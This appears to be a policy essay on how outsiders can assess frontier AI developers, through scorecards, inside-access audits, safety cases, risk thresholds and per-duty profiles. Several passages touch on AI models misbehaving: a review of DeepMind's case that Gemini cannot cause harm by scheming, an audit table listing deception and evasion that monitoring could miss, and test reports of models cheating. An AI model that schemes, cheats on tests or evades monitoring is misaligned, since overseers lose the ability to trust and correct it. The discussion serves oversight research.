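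Changes in particular disclosures are better evidence of decline. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Rankings within each edition are also informative. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. In any given year, all six faced the same questions, so a generally stricter test can't explain the reversal, though a change of subject matter might. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

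### When companies weaken their promises

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, replaced their safety frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which allowed the researchers to compare versions.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outsiders test the safeguards | No commitment to outside tests of the safeguards |
| xAI | Notifies law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
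| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Updates its safety case for a released model | May update it "if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Sets a threshold for speeding up AI research, with twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example | Compares the pace only with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three oversight bodies | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

All these changes lowered scores on particular criteria. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves. But neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened here. Anthropic, by contrast, published its reasons at length when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

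A grader who reads only the current frameworks can miss that a low score reflects a commitment the developer has dropped. For example, scores are very low for promising to look for unlisted kinds of risk, but the first version of OpenAI's framework promised a dedicated team effort to identify new categories of risk. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that such a promise is premature.

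A developer can look more reliable by weakening its promises. Suppose it makes ten promises and keeps eight, a rate of 80%. If it withdraws the two it breaks, its rate rises to 100% and its deficient-performance gap disappears, although its behavior has not changed. If those two duties are reasonable and no law requires them, they move to the deficient-standards gap, and the total gap stays the same.

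To prevent this, an assessor can keep a register of the strongest version of each promise a company has ever made, and score its conduct against both the current promises and the register. The developer in the example would get 100% against its current promises and 80% against the register. Each entry should include the old and new wording, the company's reason for the change and the date. The date matters because a change made just before a release that the old promise would have delayed is more suspicious than one made a year earlier.

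An assessor should remove an old promise from the register when outside experts agree that its replacement protects people at least as well. Otherwise, the register could penalize companies for learning. Anthropic, for example, outgrew most of its autonomy tests, and holding it to a promise to run them forever would make nobody safer. Companies might also promise less if they could never withdraw a promise. The register can't be used to rank companies, because one that never promised anything has nothing to withdraw.

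### Whether scoring changes what companies do

Some of the best evidence that public scores can improve a product comes from two audits of facial recognition described by Bommasani and colleagues. In the first, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. About a year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' systems again and found much smaller differences. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, and found differences about as large as those in the first audit.

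This comparison is unusually informative because it measured how the products behaved and included companies that nobody had scored before. But it covered only five companies, which may have differed in other ways.

Lauren Kogen's 2022 study examined Ranking Digital Rights, whose company index is more like those for AI. The 2018 ranking covered the free-expression and privacy policies of 26 large technology and telecommunications companies. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kogen concluded that the ranking had clear influence and that indexes can be useful to social movements. But the ranking assessed policies, so its influence on those policies doesn't show how users fared. The companies that agreed to an interview may also have been those that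 took the ranking most seriously.

The transparency index has changed what AI companies publish. AI21 Labs released the first model card for its flagship model during the 2024 edition. Wang and colleagues found no public information on the protection of model weights at 11 of 16 companies. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 disclosed their measures, partly because the index had prompted them to. The two groups of companies only partly overlap, and disclosing these measures does not show that the weights are harder to steal.

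Bommasani and colleagues also made the same kind of comparison as the facial recognition audits. In the second edition, companies that had appeared in the first scored only about one point higher than new ones. Scoring may still have an effect, because all 14 companies had just filled in the same report and knew what the researchers wanted.

Several findings suggest that companies often take the easier steps, such as describing risks, without the harder ones, such as testing for them. In 2024, 12 of the 14 companies described their models' risks, but only five evaluated unintentional harm and four evaluated deliberate misuse. In 2025, eight of 13 listed the safeguards trained into their models, and three published tests of how well these worked. That year's scores also rose by an average of 9.7 points while the companies discussed their first results with the researchers in August and September.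 This left time to clarify documents but not to change much else.

Five of the largest companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

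In December 2025 the institute that publishes the AI Safety Index advised Meta to complete the index's questionnaire and be more transparent about how it protects whistleblowers. Meta then completed the questionnaire, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. But its treatment of dissenters was still at odds with its whistleblowing policy.

Even when a company really improves, the grades may not be the reason. The institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so the law may have influenced companies more than the grades did.

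An assessor can look for evidence that would be hard to produce by editing a document.

| Subject | May be only paperwork | Better evidence of changed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | The company publishes a policy | Staff who raise concerns keep their jobs, and the company stops enforcing agreements that silence them |
| Outside testing | The system card names an evaluator | The evaluator confirms its access and dates, and its findings delayed or changed a release |
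| Security of weights | The company describes its defences | An outside team tries to steal the weights and fails |
| Safeguards | The company lists them | Attacks that the company has not seen before succeed less often |

Graders could also hold back a few indicators until the deadline for evidence has passed. If a company improves on the published indicators but not on the hidden ones, it has probably prepared for the test. If graders kept some of the hidden indicators secret and reused them in the next edition, they would also have a fixed set of questions for measuring the trend.

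## Audits, safety cases, risk thresholds and unaggregated profiles

Scorecard authors can't see much of the evidence that would show whether a company has changed its practices or only improved its paperwork, because that evidence is inside the company. Auditors can see some of it if the company gives them access. Safety cases, risk thresholds and unaggregated profiles address other weaknesses of a single grade. All four are slower to produce or harder to read than a letter grade, so the choice depends on the decision someone has to make.

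### Audits with inside access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, and judge developers' practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four assurance levels, based on how much access the auditors had and how much they checked.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could miss |
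|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Some inner workings of several systems, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff from across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
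| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights, and major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

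The levels describe confidence, not safety. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible.

An audit begins with a contract that sets its scope and the auditors' access. The auditors run their own tests, read internal records and interview staff. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft but should have no say in the conclusions. The published version, which may be a summary, gives the scope, the assurance level and any reservations. Brundage and colleagues also want a conclusion to lapse when something important changes, such as when the developer connects the model to a new tool or relaxes a filter.

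Auditors can answer questions that outsiders can't answer from public documents. Suppose a developer promised to finish its cyber tests before releasing a model. A level 1 auditor would largely have to rely on the company's account. A level 2 auditor could rerun a sample of the tests and read the release records to see whether staff waited for the results. They could also find basic failures in the security of model weights, a subject on which most companies' public documents contain almost no useful information.

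An auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. Google's models, for example, cheated at very different rates in Gray Swan's tests, so auditing only the best one would reveal little about the others. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

In January 2026 they considered level 1 the best that anyone had achieved. They thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year and levels 3 and 4 possibly in 2027, if companies and governments invested in the methods. Outside scrutiny currently includes testing by the UK AI Security Institute and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The EU Code of Practice asks signatories for independent evaluations when they can find qualified evaluators, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

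Finding enough evaluators may be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff for this work. They knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before its release. Their proposal covers only closed-weight models, so much of it wouldn't apply to Mistral or DeepSeek.

Money is less of an obstacle, since even a $1 million audit is small next to a large developer's revenue.

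### Who pays the auditor

Developers and philanthropists currently fund most outside assessments. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a more lenient one next time, which puts pressure on the auditor to be lenient. Fixing the fee in advance, regardless of the result, doesn't remove this pressure. Even an evaluator who takes no money may soften a report to keep access to the developer's next model.

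Rules in other fields treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because an auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%, and there are not many more developers than that. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit, or auditors who also have other kinds of clients. They also want a ban on lead auditors holding direct shares in the company they audit, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

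The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry or businesses that use the models. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these because there is little evidence on how well they work, but at level 3 they would forbid payment by the audited company. Several of them work for organisations that could be hired to do the audits, including METR and Apollo Research. Insurers have good reason to want accurate findings, but mainly about losses they would cover. A catastrophe far above the policy's limit would cost them no more than one that just reached it.

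A levy seems better for catastrophic risks, provided a regulator also assigns the auditors. The developer would then control neither the fee nor the choice of auditor. It could still withhold information, so either the law would have to guarantee access, or auditors would have to treat an unjustified refusal as grounds for an adverse finding, as financial auditors do.

Audits could also create their own expectation gap. One sample conclusion for assurance level 1 begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence". A newspaper could easily shorten that to "auditors find no danger". Stating the assurance level prominently would only partly prevent this.

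### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, from evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. The developer states a claim, explains why it should be true, and attaches evidence to each step. Here is a simplified, invented case for releasing a model:

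- Claim: during the next six months, public access to the model will not enable anyone without hacking skills to shut down a hospital's computers.
- Argument: such a person would need the model to plan the attack and write the code. The model is not skilled enough to do this reliably, and its safeguards would block the requests.
- Evidence: in a trial, 40 novices who used the model did no better than 40 who used only a search engine. A red team failed to get past the safeguards in 200 attempts.

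A reviewer would challenge all three. The claim leaves out people with some hacking skill, who may gain far more from the model than novices do. The novices may have had one afternoon, while a criminal can spend months. Two hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%, and criminals can try more than 200 times. The case also lists no events that would end the six months early, such as a new tool that lets the model run code on other machines.

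Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. The developer has to answer it, narrow the claim or improve the safeguards. A scorecard might give the developer full marks for running a trial and hiring a red team, even if the results don't justify releasing the model.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do this, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If both are necessary, lacking either is enough to rule out severe harm from scheming, so the case depends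 heavily on whether they are.

The reviewers first had to define severe harm themselves, because DeepMind had not. They chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Then they looked for cases of severe harm that had happened without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software change sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes.

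The second example falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion definition. Both examples show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage, but they were accidents, so they don't prove that a scheming model could get a harmful change approved without hiding its purpose. DeepMind, however, had offered little evidence that stealth was necessary. It cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked example or formal threat model in the paper.

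The review of one argument about one model took about four person-months, with little help from DeepMind. The reviewers never learned whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

A developer can write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". They criticise AI researchers for usually starting the case when the model is ready for release, whereas engineers in older industries start during design. Aircraft engineers don't consider an engine safe just because its test flights ended without a crash. Feakins and colleagues also point to a published AI safety case template that cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, but didn't argue why that evidence was sufficient.

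The missing argument is a more serious problem than the departure from tradition. Without an argument linking a good test result to the claim, a reviewer can't tell whether the result supports the claim or only concerns the same subject. Departing from tradition is not a fault in itself, and designers can inspect less of a language model than of a jet engine.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues, though DeepMind has since weakened its promise to update them. Safety cases have more force in Britain's nuclear industry, where an operator needs a licence and must submit its case to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The draft 2026 edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* still has a chapter on safety cases. An AI developer can usually release a model even if outside reviewers find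 its case unconvincing.

### The argument for risk thresholds

A safety case must show that a system is "acceptably" safe, so someone must decide what is acceptable. A risk threshold does this by setting the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. Most developers' frameworks use capability thresholds instead, but a model can cross one without creating much risk, for example if few criminals can access it.

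Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how a threshold would work. A company or regulator first sets a limit on risk. The company then estimates the risk of releasing its model and, if the estimate is above the limit, adds safeguards and estimates again. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Using the same unit for different dangers, such as expected deaths, also helps the company avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting a larger one. A limit on risk goes out of date more slowly than a list of required tests.

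The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For now, they would mainly help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

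Experts seem to share this caution. For the white paper *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people from universities, companies, governments and civil society to take a survey in September and October 2024. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
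| Companies should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The survey is limited evidence for thresholds. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied it. Fewer than 120 people answered the later questions, including the one about a strict rule. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 argument for thresholds, so the two papers are not independent.

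### How aviation and nuclear regulators set limits

Aviation regulators set a separate limit for each severity of failure. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a failure that could injure passengers may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for failures that could kill a few people, and once in a billion hours for catastrophic failures, which usually destroy the aircraft.

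The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the last number comes from. Accidents caused by aircraft systems had been happening about four times in 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each one gets a hundredth of the total:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

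The limit therefore combines accident records, a wish to do better and a rough assumption. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes on which to base a limit.

According to the FAA, a calculation alone generally can't show that a catastrophic aircraft failure is improbable enough, because the inputs are too uncertain. Designers must also ensure that no single part's failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. A similar rule for AI could forbid releasing a model if the failure of one safeguard would be enough to cause a disaster. Developers could apply this rule without estimating any probabilities.

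Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must show that the yearly risk of severe damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000, and that the yearly risk of a large release of radiation is below 1 in a million. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls its safety targets "goals", not limits.

Britain combines numerical risk limits with regulatory judgement. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. An operator that has met the upper limit may therefore still have to improve safety, but the regulator has to judge each plant separately.

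A regulator can't settle AI's risk limit by copying a number from another industry. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths varied from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The regulator would also have to specify whether the limit covers one model, one company or the whole industry. American rocket launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. The launch regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same. Applying the old figure of 30 to the combined risk would have made the rule three times as strict.

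### When the estimate straddles the limit

Suppose a regulator tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that criminals will use one developer's model in a cyberattack that does more than $10 billion in damage. Three equally credible teams estimate the chance at 1 in a million, 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 1,000.

The median estimate, 1 in 30,000, is comfortably below the limit. The mean is above it:

(0.000001 + 0.000033 + 0.001) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00034, or about 1 in 2,900

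The mean is the better estimate of the overall risk, because a one-in-three chance that the most worried team is right already adds 1 in 3,000. But a company that reported the median could truthfully claim to have met the limit, so the regulator has to specify which figure counts before anyone makes an estimate.

The next step is to find out why the teams disagree. Suppose they all think that a capable group will try such an attack in one year out of ten and that, if the group got past the model's safeguards, one attempt in ten would do that much damage. They disagree only about the chance that the group gets past the safeguards, which they put at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 10.

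Testers can estimate the safeguards' failure rate by running realistic, independent attack campaigns. If 1,000 campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, and the yearly risk is at most about 1 in 33,000. The model then meets the limit, provided the other two figures are right and real criminals are no better than the testers. If 30 of the 1,000 campaigns succeed, the estimated risk is about 1 in 3,300, and the developer has to improve the safeguards or withhold the model.

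Sometimes nobody can run enough realistic tests to establish whether the risk is above or below the limit. If the possible damage can't be reversed, there is a strong case for making the developer bear the burden of that uncertainty, by delaying the model or releasing it only to customers it can monitor. Delay has drawbacks too, especially if the model would help defenders, so the regulator should set a date for reviewing new evidence.

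No AI regulator appears to enforce a numerical limit like this in 2026. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code set their own limits. Setting a limit is easier than producing estimates reliable enough to compare with it and employing enough experts at the regulator to check them.

### A profile instead of an average

Aviation's separate limits also suggest a way to present results about AI companies. Having very few minor faults doesn't allow an aircraft to have more catastrophic ones. Similarly, a profile shows a company's performance on each duty separately, against the minimum standard for that duty.

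To build an unaggregated profile, an assessor takes duties from polls, laws and companies' promises and sets a pass mark for each before looking at the results. The assessor then collects the evidence, rates its strength and identifies which part of the expectation gap each unmet duty belongs to. This sample profile is for an invented large developer in California that does not offer its models in Europe and has never promised outside testing.

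| Duty | Public expectation | Legal requirement | Evidence | Strength of evidence | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have outsiders test each model for severe risks before release | 59% to 89% support, depending on the question | None, though California requires disclosure of any outside involvement | The evaluator confirms that testing began two weeks after release | Strong, because an outsider confirms the date | Deficient standards |
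| Publish a summary of risk assessments by the release date | 89% support compulsory disclosure of safety-test results | SB 53 requires it | The summary came out 19 days late | Strong, because both dates are public | Deficient performance |
| Protect model weights from theft | No clear polling | SB 53 requires a policy for unreleased weights, which the developer must follow | The company describes its defences, but no outsider has tested them | Weak, because it is only the company's word | Unknown |

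An enforcement agency would start with the second row, where the developer appears to have broken the law. A legislator would be more interested in the first, where the developer broke no rule but did less than most people want. The third row shows a need for an audit and a public poll on weight security.

A single score would lose most of this. If the late test and the late summary each earned half a point, and weight security could earn anything from zero to one, the developer would score between one and two points out of three. A company that completed the test and the summary on time but left its weights unguarded could also score two.

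Minimum standards can encourage companies to do just enough to pass, so the profile should show the actual measurement next to the pass mark. Someone also has to choose the pass marks, and lenient ones would make the whole industry look safe. Length is a larger difficulty, because thirty duties for nine companies would fill 270 rows, and journalists would probably count the failures and publish a ranking anyway.

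A profile based on public documents would cost about as much as a scorecard, because most of the work in both is collecting and checking evidence. Adding level 2 audits of nine companies would cost at least $9 million a round.

Nobody appears to publish a complete profile of this kind yet. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker close to this, which would list each company's policies, applicable regulations, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Existing scorecards provide some of this information, such as Gray Swan's separate test results and the Future of Life Institute's domain grades.

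### Choosing a method for a decision

| Method | Decisions it can serve | Decisions it serves badly |
|---|---|---|
| Audit with inside access | Whether a developer kept a promise, whether an insurer or large customer should rely on its claims | Anything about a developer that refuses access |
| Safety case | Whether to release a particular model, and with what restrictions | Which of several companies is safest |
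| Risk threshold | How strong safeguards must be, when a regulator should step in | Close calls, where the uncertainty is larger than the distance from the limit |
| Unaggregated profile | Which company to investigate, which duty to write into law, which supplier or employer meets one specific need | Anything that requires a quick overall answer |
| Composite index | Whether the industry is roughly good enough, which companies deserve a closer look | Whether a model is safe to release, whether a company broke the law |

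The first three methods work best together. A regulator can set the risk threshold, the developer can write a safety case to show that its model stays below that threshold, and auditors can check whether the evidence is genuine. Britain's nuclear regulator already combines risk limits with reviewed safety cases. Using all three methods for AI would be worth the expense for the few models that could contribute to a catastrophe, but excessive for every small update.

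A simple grade is still useful. Audits and detailed safety cases depend on the developer's cooperation unless a law compels it, so the least cooperative companies may never have either. The Future of Life Institute could grade DeepSeek and Mistral even though neither answered its questionnaire. A grade is also much cheaper than nine audits, and voters and legislators are more likely to look at it than at 270 rows. If safety assessors don't publish an overall judgement, someone who knows less about the evidence may publish one instead.

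Anyone who publishes a grade should put the profile directly beneath it, show the range of grades possible given the missing evidence, and name any minimum standard the company failed. The invented developer's result might read "C (possible range D to B), with one apparent breach of the law", which is still short enough for a headline.
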